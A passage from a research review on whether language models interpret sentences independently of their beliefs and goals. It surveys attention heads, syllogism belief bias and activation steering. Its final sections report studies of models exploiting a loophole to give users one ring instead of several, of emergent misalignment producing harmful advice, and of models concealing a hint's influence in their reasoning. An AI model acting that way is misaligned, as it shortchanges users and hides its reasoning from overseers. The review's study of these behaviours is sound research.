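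The results for the lures were less consistent. Implausibility strengthened the link to the lure in four of the seven cases. In both models, the direct-object head linked the lure to the verb more strongly than it linked the real object, which McGee and Blank suggest may be a case of meaning overriding grammar. Distance may explain part of this. In "showed the sculpture a visitor", the lure is two words after the verb, where direct objects usually are. In BERT, the word in that position had about the same weight whether or not it made a sensible object.

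### Word meanings or beliefs?

An older argument for encapsulation is that language models can follow grammar even in sentences that make no sense. For example, after "the colorless green ideas that I ate with the chair", they correctly prefer "sleep" to "sleeps". McGee and Blank reply that a parser may work without sensible meaning and still use meaning when it is available. They also cite studies in which models represented grammatical structure less accurately in nonsense sentences than in ordinary ones.

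Caplan's worry about tests on which outside knowledge is useless concerns failures to find an effect, so it doesn't apply to the BERT result. Plausibility affected the attention heads even though BERT has access to the whole sentence and the grammar alone determines which noun is the direct object.

However, the team changed only the sentences, not the model's beliefs. An encapsulated component can respond differently to different sentences, so the result refutes encapsulation only if the information about what guides show to visitors came from outside the component. That information could instead be stored in the head's own weights, or in the vectors for "sculpture" and "visitor". A head that had learned only that direct objects are usually inanimate would also link "visitor" to "showed" less strongly. Fodor's defenders give the same reply about people when they say that "roaches" makes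 "ant" easier to recognize through links inside the lexicon.

The position of the heads gives this reply some support. GPT-2's three heads are all in the first five of its 12 layers, whereas Meng and colleagues found that a larger GPT-2 retrieved facts mainly in its middle layers. Associations between words are therefore a more likely source than retrieved facts.

McGee and Blank raise the related problem that plausible combinations of words are also common, so the heads may respond to familiarity. They propose adding sentences such as "The guide showed the visitor a cyanotype", which is plausible but rare (a cyanotype is a kind of photographic print). This would separate plausibility from familiarity but not word meaning from belief, since knowing that a cyanotype is a picture is arguably part of knowing the word.

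The experiment is good evidence that these heads don't process grammar in isolation from word meaning. This counts against the model having an encapsulated parser of the kind Fodor described, though critics such as Prinz doubt that people have one either. The model could still have an encapsulated semantic component, since that may use word meanings.

### Forcing a head onto the wrong noun

Attention weights also don't show how much a head affects the model's output. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 small with four heads that link verbs to their subjects. One of them, head 4-3, appears to be the head that McGee and Blank used for subjects. Timkey and Linzen took sentences such as "The woman by the window is" and forced all four heads to put all their attention at the verb on "window". If these heads determine what GPT-2 treats as the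 subject, it should then assign a higher probability to "dusty" than to "amused" as the next word.

They measured the result on a scale with two reference points, "The woman is" and "The window is":

subject preference = (p − p_window) / (p_woman − p_window)

Here p is the probability of "amused" when the choice is only between "amused" and "dusty". A subject preference of 1 means that the model continues the full sentence as it would continue "The woman is", and 0 means that it continues the sentence as it would continue "The window is". If p is 0.9 after "The woman is", 0.1 after "The window is" and 0.7 after the full sentence, the subject preference is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

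Across 46 usable sentences, the average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the right noun as the subject. By this measure, redirecting the subject heads did not have a reliably larger effect than redirecting four heads chosen at random. A second measure, which covered every possible next word, showed a somewhat larger effect for the subject heads. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the model may also carry information about the subject elsewhere.

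Implausibility only shifts the attention weights, whereas Timkey and Linzen forced them entirely onto the wrong word. So the shift McGee and Blank found for subjects probably had little effect on which noun GPT-2 treated as the subject. Timkey and Linzen didn't test the heads for direct objects, which could matter more.

Ryu (2023), in *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, identified 18 attention heads in the same model that respond to plausibility. Because plates can shatter and letters can't, "shattered" should be less surprising after "the plate that the butler accidentally" than after "the letter that the butler accidentally". The 18 heads usually gave more weight to the plausible noun, whether or not it was grammatically related to the verb. Head 4-3 is one of them, which fits McGee and Blank's claim that it doesn't track grammar alone.

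Plausibility changed the verb's surprisal by about 4.8 bits. After Ryu removed the 18 heads, the difference fell to 0.8 bits and was no longer significant. Removing 18 random heads also reduced it, but only to 2.4 bits. Much of the reduction came from removing a single head in the first layer. That head was not especially good at picking out plausible nouns, and removing it made GPT-2 worse at predicting text in general. As with the subject heads, the weights were a poor guide to what the model depends on.

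### Who did what to whom

Plausibility helps a model only if one reading is more plausible than another. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) removed that help by using sentences in which either person could have done the action. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with two variants. "The author was saved by the lawyer" describes the same event in a different form, while "The author saved the lawyer" has the same form but reverses the roles.

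The team recorded the activity of GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B at the full stop that ends each sentence. In BERT, whose attention heads work in both directions, they recorded it at a special marker before the first word. In all four models, the activity for the original sentence was closer to the activity for a sentence with the roles reversed than to the activity for a passive sentence describing the same event. People rated the original as more similar to the passive. The models may still have represented who did what to whom, because overall similarity depends on everything the activity represents, and a small part of the activity could carry the roles.

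To look for such a part, the team wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical forms, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a classifier on pairs of sentences in ten of the forms to tell whether the same person was the giver in both, then tested it on the other two. When the classifier used the activity in the models' layers, its accuracy was mostly below 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did much better with the attention weights of single heads in BERT, reaching 79 per cent with the best head. In most of the forms, that head's weights were higher for the giver than for the receiver. The team could not run this analysis on the other three models because it sometimes needs attention weights from a word to a later one, which those models lack.

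That head is a better candidate for part of a semantic component than one that tracks direct objects, because it carries the roles across different grammatical forms. But the classifier shows only that the information is present, not that BERT uses it. Denning and colleagues didn't test this by altering the head, or check whether implausible sentences change its weights. They also excluded models with assistant training.

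### Finding a syntax tree inside a model

Another way to look for a parser is to train a probe to recover a sentence's syntax tree, which shows how its words depend on each other. One common type of probe learns a linear map of the model's activity in which the distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the tree. If models rely on these trees, the models from which probes recover more accurate trees should also do better on grammar tests.

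Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, used three types of probe to recover syntax trees from 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, and compared the trees' accuracy with the models' scores on BLiMP. The best probe's accuracy explained about 5 per cent of the variation in scores between models, which was not statistically significant. Most of the models do well on BLiMP, so there was little variation to explain, but comparisons on individual sentences gave similar results. These compared the probe's success in finding the crucial link in a sentence, such as the one between a verb and its subject, with the model's success on the same sentence. On three of four difficult sets of sentences, the two disagreed 40 to 60 per cent of the time in most models, about as often as two coin tosses would.

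Probe accuracy did correlate with better scores on one kind of grammar, the agreement of words like "himself" with the nouns they refer to. But a control probe, which the team trained on word meanings rather than syntax, also predicted scores on one set of grammar tests, so one such correlation is weak evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues didn't alter the models, so the trees may still have some use. But neither a readable tree nor a head that follows grammar is good evidence that researchers have found the parser. McGee and Blank chose heads as the most likely place for encapsulated grammar, but acknowledge that it could be elsewhere in the network.

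### Plausibility in larger models

BERT and GPT-2 small are tiny by current standards, and studies of larger models have mostly tested their answers rather than their attention heads. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash about sentences with clauses nested inside each other, such as "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". With one or two nested clauses, the models answered about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences. With three or more, they did better on plausible sentences, and with six the average gap was more than nine percentage points.

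The larger models may therefore rely on plausibility when the grammar gets too hard to follow. But the plausible and implausible sentences differed in wording, though they had the same structure. The implausible ones were made by swapping verbs between nouns, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted", so unusual verbs may have caused some of the errors. Plausibility also made the models less accurate on questions about what an action led to.

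Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested models on short sentences, asking, for example, whether a bartender had blended a cocktail or the cocktail had blended the bartender. To make the task harder, they placed sums between the words and told the models to solve those too. With sums to solve, GPT-4o made more mistakes on implausible sentences in four of six grammatical forms, particularly those like the passive, where small words such as "by" determine who did what. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, showed the same tendency but still answered nearly everything correctly. Four other models did worse on implausible sentences whenever sums were present, even if they could ignore them, so the cause for these models may have been the interruptions to the sentence.

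The models did well on the implausible sentences without the sums, partly because Emura and Sugawara left out models and grammatical forms that scored low on the plain version. Still, a model that correctly reports that the cocktail blended the bartender must have worked out the literal meaning even though it is implausible. This is compatible with a component like Borg's, which delivers literal content regardless of what the model believes.

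The mistakes are harder to interpret, because a wrong answer can arise after parsing. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), the best model, o1-preview, correctly answered only 78 per cent of questions about sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A model that says the man hunted the deer may have taken "the deer" as the object of "hunted". Or it may have parsed the sentence correctly and then judged that a man hunting near a deer was probably hunting it.

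## Does belief affect what a model infers from a sentence?

The sentence "A man was hunting when a deer ran into the woods" suggests that he was probably hunting the deer, but that doesn't follow from it. What follows from a sentence depends on its meaning, and a conclusion can be true without following. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. People often accept an argument because they believe its conclusion, or reject it because they don't. Psychologists call this belief bias, and researchers who study language models usually call it a content effect.

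Fodor placed inference in the central systems, which beliefs are supposed to influence, so belief bias alone would not refute him. It would count against an encapsulated semantic component only if belief changed how the model interpreted the premises or the conclusion.

### Labradors, dogs and cats

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises. Each of the four arguments below pairs a valid or invalid form with a believable or unbelievable conclusion.

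| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are retrievers. All retrievers are dogs. So all labradors are dogs. | All labradors are retrievers. All retrievers are cats. So all labradors are cats. |
| Invalid | All labradors are animals. All dogs are animals. So all labradors are dogs. | All labradors are animals. All cats are animals. So all labradors are cats. |

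The valid argument about cats has a false premise, but if both premises were true, labradors would have to be cats. The conclusions of the invalid arguments don't follow from their true premises, because two groups can both be animals without one belonging to the other. Someone who looked only at the conclusions would judge the top left and bottom right arguments correctly and the other two incorrectly.

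In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar bias in language models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 (*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, 2022, revised for publication in 2024). Every model judged syllogisms more accurately when logic and belief agreed, and the models tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable.

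Lampinen and colleagues found no significant effect of belief on accuracy in an easier task, where the models had to complete "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". The models could usually work out what a false premise implied, but they were less confident when the right answer contradicted what people believe, even after a correction for how likely each answer was without the question.

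### Newer models and written reasoning

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters on syllogisms about things like labradors, dogs and canines. They measured the content effect by comparing accuracy (A) on the four kinds of argument:

content effect = ½ × [(A valid believable − A valid unbelievable) + (A invalid unbelievable − A invalid believable)]

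A value of 0 means believability makes no difference, and 1 means it completely determines the answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Direct" means the model answered at once, and "reasoned" means it wrote out its reasoning first.

| Model | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct | 100.0 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 0.348 |
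| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoned | 98.7 | 93.1 | 86.7 | 100.0 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoned | 98.7 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B, direct | 96.0 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoned | 98.7 | 87.4 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 0.064 |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the two gaps are 39.1 and 30.5 points, an average of about 35 points. When answering directly, seven of the ten models did worse on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions than on invalid arguments with believable ones, which reverses the usual human pattern. The smallest Qwen2.5 model accepted only 28.7 per cent of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

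Written reasoning reduced the content effect in nearly every model, often almost to zero. Qwen3-32B became more accurate overall, but its small bias remained. The Qwen3 models are trained to reason at length, but Bertolazzi and colleagues asked them to keep their reasoning short, so the results may understate what these models can do.

In 2026 SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, included a task on separating content from formal reasoning, with syllogisms in several languages. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

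score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

If the content effect is in percentage points, a system with 96 per cent accuracy scores 96 with no content effect but only about 46 with an effect of two points. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) objects that a score this sensitive, calculated from a small sample, can penalise good systems too much. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how much bias remains. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry that relied on small language models trained partly on logical notation, scored 27.80 per cent even though the training had substantially reduced the bias.

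Several teams avoided the problem by not letting the language model make the final judgement. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that rewrites each argument in a standard form showing its structure, then analyses it with fixed rules. The UFAL-CUNI team had a language model translate arguments into logical formulas for a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows. The model, Qwen3 4B, judged syllogisms poorly and with a strong content effect, but its translations were still useful to the prover. This suggests that a model can often represent the structure of an argument correctly and still judge it wrongly. But asking the model to translate an argument may also change how it reads it.

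### A circuit that suppresses the middle term

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Medium that complete syllogisms. They gave the model "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and measured how much it preferred C to B. Using activation patching, they found a circuit that works in four stages:

1. Some attention heads push the model towards B, because B followed "A are" in the first premise.
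2. Heads in layers 5 to 7 detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this information to make B less likely.
4. Later heads, including ones in layers 14, 15 and 18, carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the answer.

To test the circuit, the team replaced the activity of every other attention head with its average. The circuit alone fully restored performance on arguments with letters, and it also worked well on arguments with true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." It did not restore performance on arguments with false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Removing the circuit harmed performance on all three kinds of argument.

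Kim and colleagues suggest that heads outside the circuit bring in world knowledge and contaminate the reasoning. But if those heads mainly pushed the model away from "blond", removing them should have helped, and the circuit did worse without them. This suggests that some of them help the model reach a conclusion to which it would otherwise assign a low probability.

Another experiment gives better evidence of contamination. The subject of the argument, such as "men", should not affect whether the model prefers "mortal" to "humans", since the reasoning is the same for any subject. When the team replaced the subject in arguments that used words, the preference for the right answer fell by an average of 0.66 in the model's raw scores. In arguments that used letters, the average change was 0.00. The effect with words varied widely (the reported spread is 1.27), and it need not come from beliefs,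 because "men" and "mortal" may simply be associated in the training text.

False premises do not consistently make other models worse at completing arguments either. Llama 3.2 1B completed 81 per cent of arguments with true premises and 70 per cent of those with false ones, but Pythia 1B did better with false premises (43 per cent) than with true ones (31 per cent).

This task doesn't require the model to judge whether an argument is valid, so a bias towards answering "valid" or "invalid" can't explain the results. World knowledge or word associations must have affected the inference in some other way. But the circuit mainly selects which earlier word to repeat, and the experiment doesn't show that the model misunderstood the premises.

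### Steering away from the bias

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the bias from eight models with up to 9 billion parameters. They first trained probes to tell valid from invalid arguments and plausible from implausible ones. Both kinds of probe were most accurate about three quarters of the way through the layers. They then steered each model in those later layers, at the last word of the prompt, using the difference between its average activations when it answered correctly and when it didn't.

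The table gives results for three models, each at its best steering strength, and for a fourth with a more elaborate method. Accuracy is in per cent and the content effect is in percentage points. Perplexity is measured on ordinary English text.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Content effect before → after | Perplexity before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 | 24.3 → 24.8 |
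| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 | 19.0 → 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 | 14.6 → 15.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (conditional steering) | 77.8 → 92.6 | 17.5 → 4.0 | Not reported |

Steering did little harm to the prediction of English text, though it raised Gemma's perplexity on Chinese by 12 per cent. Its effects on other kinds of reasoning were mixed. On a set of deductive problems, Gemma's accuracy fell from 62.2 to 52.2 per cent, while Llama's and Qwen's rose slightly. The team did not test grammar separately.

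These content effects are not comparable with those of Bertolazzi and colleagues, because this measure also includes the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. A model that called every argument valid would have a large content effect, even though belief played no part in its answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a general preference for one answer. Steering in one direction did make the models more accurate on valid arguments, and steering in the other made them more accurate on invalid ones.

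The conditional method, K-CAST, uses this fact. It compares the model's activity on a new argument with stored activity from arguments already labelled valid or invalid. It steers the model one way if most of the closest matches are valid and the other way if most are invalid. So K-CAST partly makes the decision for the model. Its success with Llama 3.2 3B shows that the model's activity contained more information about validity than its answers reflected, but not that the model had begun to reason differently.

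In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model process an argument about flowers as it would process one about X and Y. They trained small networks to turn the model's activity on arguments with words into its activity on arguments with letters, and blended the result into the middle layers at every word of the argument. Their score multiplied accuracy by one minus the accuracy gap between arguments where logic and belief agree and those where they conflict. The average score across six models rose from 58.1 to 97.0 per cent in English, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, although the training used only English. Written reasoning reached only 72.0 in English, so it does not remove the bias as reliably as the results for the Qwen3 models might suggest.

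This method changes activity at the premises, but that does not show that the bias begins there, because Maraia and colleagues calculate one correction from the end of the prompt and apply it to all the words. They also train the small networks to separate valid from invalid arguments. The networks could therefore be computing the answer themselves and supplying it to the model, much as the complicated maps studied by Sutter and colleagues could compute a variable that the model never did.

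### Misreading the premises or misjudging the argument

A model's beliefs could affect its judgements of validity in two ways. They might change how the model represents "All retrievers are cats", perhaps by weakening a claim the model considers false. Or the model might represent the sentence correctly and lean towards "invalid" only when it answers.

An experimenter could tell these apart by changing a belief without changing the argument. For example:

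"All Dutch trains are vehicles. Everything with a telescope on its roof is a vehicle. So all Dutch trains have telescopes on their roofs."

This argument is invalid, and its conclusion is unbelievable until the experimenter makes the model believe in the telescopes. If the altered model accepts the argument, the experimenter can restore the semantic component's original output for the three sentences, as in the test with Marta and the telescope. The model should reject the argument again only if the belief acted through that component. Replacing all the activity at those words would be less informative, because some of it may mark the conclusion as true or false without changing how the model interprets it.

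These studies of syllogisms changed how believable a conclusion was by changing its words, not the model's beliefs. Bertolazzi and colleagues came closest to locating the influence of belief. They looked for directions in activation space that separate "valid" from "invalid" answers and "true" from "false" ones. At the last position before the answer, the two directions were fairly similar in the two models they examined most closely (cosine 0.48 to 0.64). The validity direction was much less similar to those for two control concepts (−0.17 to 0.13). In some late layers, adding or subtracting the truth direction reversed most of the models' judgements of validity. Across models and prompts, the content effect tended to be larger when the two directions were more similar.

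These results show that a sense of truth can influence the judgement at a late stage. They don't rule out an earlier influence on the premises, because the team recorded activity only immediately before the answer. The similarity of the directions can't be the whole explanation either, since it stayed about the same when written reasoning had nearly eliminated the bias. The team suspects that models learn to associate validity with truth because most valid arguments in their training text have true premises.

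Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows how one could separate the two stages by position. The study tested whether models recognise the truth of negated statements, not whether they judge syllogisms correctly. Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in all the models, but several models answered badly before assistant training and accurately afterwards. Laubrock swapped activity between the versions of a model from before and after this training, either at the words of the statement or at the words that followed it. From about the middle layers onwards, the improvement came from the words after the statement. In lower layers, the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models traced. Making the same swap between a model with a planted belief and one without it would be a useful first test for syllogisms.

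The evidence on syllogisms weakly favours a late influence. Models can work out what follows from a premise about enormous puddles, and Qwen3 4B could translate arguments whose validity it often misjudged. Written reasoning also helps most models, which would be surprising if they had seriously misread the premises. However, it lets them reread the argument and correct a mistake.

### What successful steering implies

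In their last experiment, Bertolazzi and colleagues took a model's average activity while it judged whether arguments were valid and subtracted its average activity while it judged whether statements were true. Adding 1.5 times this difference at layer 43 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 and barely changed accuracy, which went from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. In Qwen3-14B, steered at layer 26, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy reportedly rose from 86.5 to 96.7 per cent. The 96.7 figure needs checking, because the paper's main table gives the same accuracy for the unsteered model with written reasoning.

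The researchers added the same vector to every argument, so it can't have provided information about which ones were valid. Qwen2.5-32B still judged 82 per cent of the arguments correctly when believability had little influence on its answers. The model must therefore have had information about validity that it could use largely without relying on belief, and in this sense the influences of validity and belief are separable.

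But without steering, the model did not keep validity and believability separate. Both normally influence its answer, which is why there was an effect for steering to remove. The process that produces the answer is therefore not encapsulated from the model's beliefs, although the process that works out the meaning of the premises may be.

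## Does changing a model's goals change how it reads language?

In Fodor's account, neither a person's beliefs nor their desires affect their input systems. Someone who doesn't want to wash up still understands "Please do the dishes". If a language model's goals likewise don't affect how it reads, people can correct a misunderstanding by giving clearer instructions. The model may still disobey them, but it will interpret them correctly. If its goals do affect how it reads, clearer instructions may not be enough, because the same goals will affect how the model interprets those too.

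### Three explanations for one ring

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal that conflicted with a user's request. In one scenario, the model had gold rings and instructions to keep as many as it could while complying with the user, who asked for "some gold rings". Some models handed over a single ring.

The goal may have changed how the model understood the request, so that it thought the user wanted only one ring. Or the model may have understood that the user wanted several, but would claim otherwise if asked. It may also have understood the request, been ready to say so, and still handed over only one ring.

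| What the goal changes | Internal representation of the request | Answer when asked how many rings the user wanted | Rings handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Changes | One | One |
| Report | Stays the same | One | One |
| Action only | Stays the same | More than one | One |

Researchers can tell from behaviour alone when a goal has changed only the model's action, provided that the goal is still in force when they question the model. They can't tell a misunderstanding from a false report this way, because the model says and does the same things in both cases. To distinguish those, they need to look inside the model, for example by patching its representation of the request into a copy without the goal and asking the copy how many rings the user wanted.

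Internal measurements can detect influences that a model doesn't mention. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that an expert favoured answer A. They studied cases where the model's written reasoning never mentioned the hint. In two of the models, a probe identified the hinted answer more than 86 per cent of the time. Another probe, applied before the model had written any reasoning, was about as accurate at predicting whether the model would switch to the hinted answer as a separate language model that had read all the reasoning. The study tested hints rather than goals, but the same approach could help to detect a model that understands a request and misreports it.

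### Harmful values and coherent answers

Training can change a model's goals much more thoroughly than a prompt can. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on nothing but insecure code. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it told users to electrocute themselves and recommended violence as a quick way to make money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

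To measure misalignment, researchers usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Researchers exclude answers that fail the coherence test from the results, so that garbled text isn't counted as misaligned.

In the version of this filter that Domingues and colleagues used, the coherence score reflects both whether the model understood the prompt and whether it responded meaningfully. If training had made a model misread questions, many of its answers would have scored badly and been filtered out. The remaining answers can show that a model with harmful tendencies still writes fluently, but they are a poor sample for testing whether those tendencies changed what it understood.

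Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out items from the same field as the training data. They measured each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

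If a model deceived users in 20 per cent of answers before training and 60 per cent afterwards, the shift would be 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for four of the models. The capability score combines science questions, maths problems and a test of how well the model follows explicit instructions.

| Model | Average shift | Change in share of coherent answers (points) | Change in capability (points) |
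|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |

Llama-3.3-70B is a fairly good example of dissociation. Its behaviour became worse in all eight respects, while its capability hardly changed and most of its answers stayed coherent. Training on the same prompts with harmless answers barely shifted any of the models, so the content of the bad answers caused the change. But the claim that misaligned models remain coherent needs some qualification. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by more than 25 percentage points, and nobody knows how many of the discarded answers involved a misreading. Gemma-4-31B stayed coherent, but its shift was mostly limited to deception.

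It is also unclear how far emergent misalignment is a change of goals. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports results for two harmless datasets. After training on aesthetic preferences, 5.9 per cent of coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological preferences, 4.5 per cent did. Another team had reported 4.0 per cent after training on deliberately misaligned code. So a rate of a few per cent is weak evidence that a model has acquired harmful values.

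A goal should also be stable, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found misalignment to be brittle. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the responses. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly switch the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

Even if training gives a model stable new goals, that wouldn't show whether goals affect how it reads language, because the training, like retraining on new facts, may alter the semantic component itself.

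### Steering a model's character

Steering avoids this problem because it does not change the weights. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as malice or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) explains how to make one. Researchers write five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair calling for the trait and the other discouraging it. The model answers 20 questions under each instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activity under the instructions that call for the trait and its average activity under those that discourage it. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it weakens the trait.

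Izawa and colleagues tested steering on six traits in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than half a per cent, except when the researchers steered towards hallucination, or making things up. But as the steering grew stronger, the models' writing became incoherent while their MMLU scores still looked normal. Steering therefore harmed the models' writing much more than the knowledge they could use to pick an answer.

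Reducing a trait tends to harm coherence less. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), steering reduced the unwanted traits to below 6 per cent and kept coherence above 89 per cent, except in one case where a Llama model's coherence fell to 40 per cent.

Izawa and colleagues traced much of the damage to adding the vector to the residual stream, where it can disturb information unrelated to the trait. In each model they found three attention heads, all in the same layer, that contributed most to the personas. Steering only these heads changed the model's character with much less loss of coherence. This is better evidence of dissociation than the normal MMLU scores, because it suggests that steering a small part of the network can change a model's character without disrupting its language.

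This result provides little evidence about reading, however, because Izawa and colleagues tested the traits by adding the vector only to the words of the model's response, after the model had processed the question without it. To find out whether malice changes how a model reads a request, researchers would have to add the vector while the model reads it. Some of the added activity would still be available when the model answered, so they should also try adding the vector to an unrelated sentence earlier in the prompt. If the vector had the same effect on the answer in both places, it probably didn't work by changing how the model read the request.

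### Roles and the judging of evidence

People often judge evidence in favour of the conclusion they want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In one study, people who expected to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated this study and three similar ones with ten models. The models received the same information and motivating instructions as people had, but were not assigned an identity. Their opinions did not follow the human pattern. The highest correlation with people's average responses in any study was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini, which had a correlation of −0.26 in another study. Several models declined to give opinions too often for a fair comparison.

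Models behave differently when researchers give them a persona. Pate and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dash and colleagues in which models assigned traits such as political affiliation and gender showed biases that resembled motivated reasoning. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that models scored 33 per cent lower on reasoning tasks when told to answer as a physically disabled person than when told to answer as an able-bodied one. ChatGPT-3.5 could answer a question correctly in one role and get it wrong in the other.

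These results could occur without any change in the model's understanding. A model that plays a partisan is supposed to give the answers a partisan would give, and a model that relies on an offensive stereotype about disabled people may give wrong answers to questions it understands. In the gold rings example, this would correspond to a change in the report.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how role-play affects a model's internal activity. They found a direction in the activity of Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed conversations in which the model had supposedly taken on a role, such as a spiritual teacher who talks about chakras and eventually claims to be a god. For questions about chakras, the direction reversed, so false answers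 now fell where true ones had been. Answers about basic science stayed roughly where they were. A conversation in which the model only wrote a science-fiction story had much less effect.

The model's accuracy on the questions about chakras fell from 77.8 per cent to zero. If the role had stopped the model from understanding the questions, it should have scored about 50 per cent, since half of the right answers were "yes" and half were "no". Getting every question wrong suggests that it understood them and answered as its character would. The role changed what the model treated as true, at least during the conversation, but apparently not how it interpreted the questions.

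Motivated reasoning is also easy to confuse with the influence of belief, which affects how models judge syllogisms. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four current systems, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sets of 20,000 invented medical records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were the same each time, but the records described the exposure as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". The systems were most likely to answer yes for alcohol and least likely for vaccination, in line with the beliefs they had stated before seeing any data.

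Someone with no preference about the answer could reach the same conclusions, because it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence for a surprising claim. Yang therefore also examined the systems' analyses. In these records, a correct analysis showed that the exposure nearly doubled the odds of cancer, while one that adjusted for patients' later visits and medication made the effect look smaller. Some systems searched longer or chose different analyses depending on the label, which is suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. But this evidence is about how the systems weighed data, and the question "Does alcohol cause throat cancer?" presumably meant the same to them whatever answer they expected.

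### Finding a loophole in an instruction

The experiments by Choi and colleagues come closest to testing whether a goal changes how a model interprets a sentence. In the ring scenario and others like it, Llama-3.1-70B gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000 of them and regardless of their price. Yet when the researchers asked whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it chose "more than one" every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern. By the test in the table, the goal changed what these models did but not how they understood the user.

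On the usual account in linguistics, "some" literally means at least one, and listeners infer from the situation that the speaker wants several. On that account, both readings have the same literal content, though Llama's explanation that it would "interpret 'some' as the smallest possible quantity" could give a different impression. Borg would put the dispute outside her semantic module because it concerns the user's intentions.

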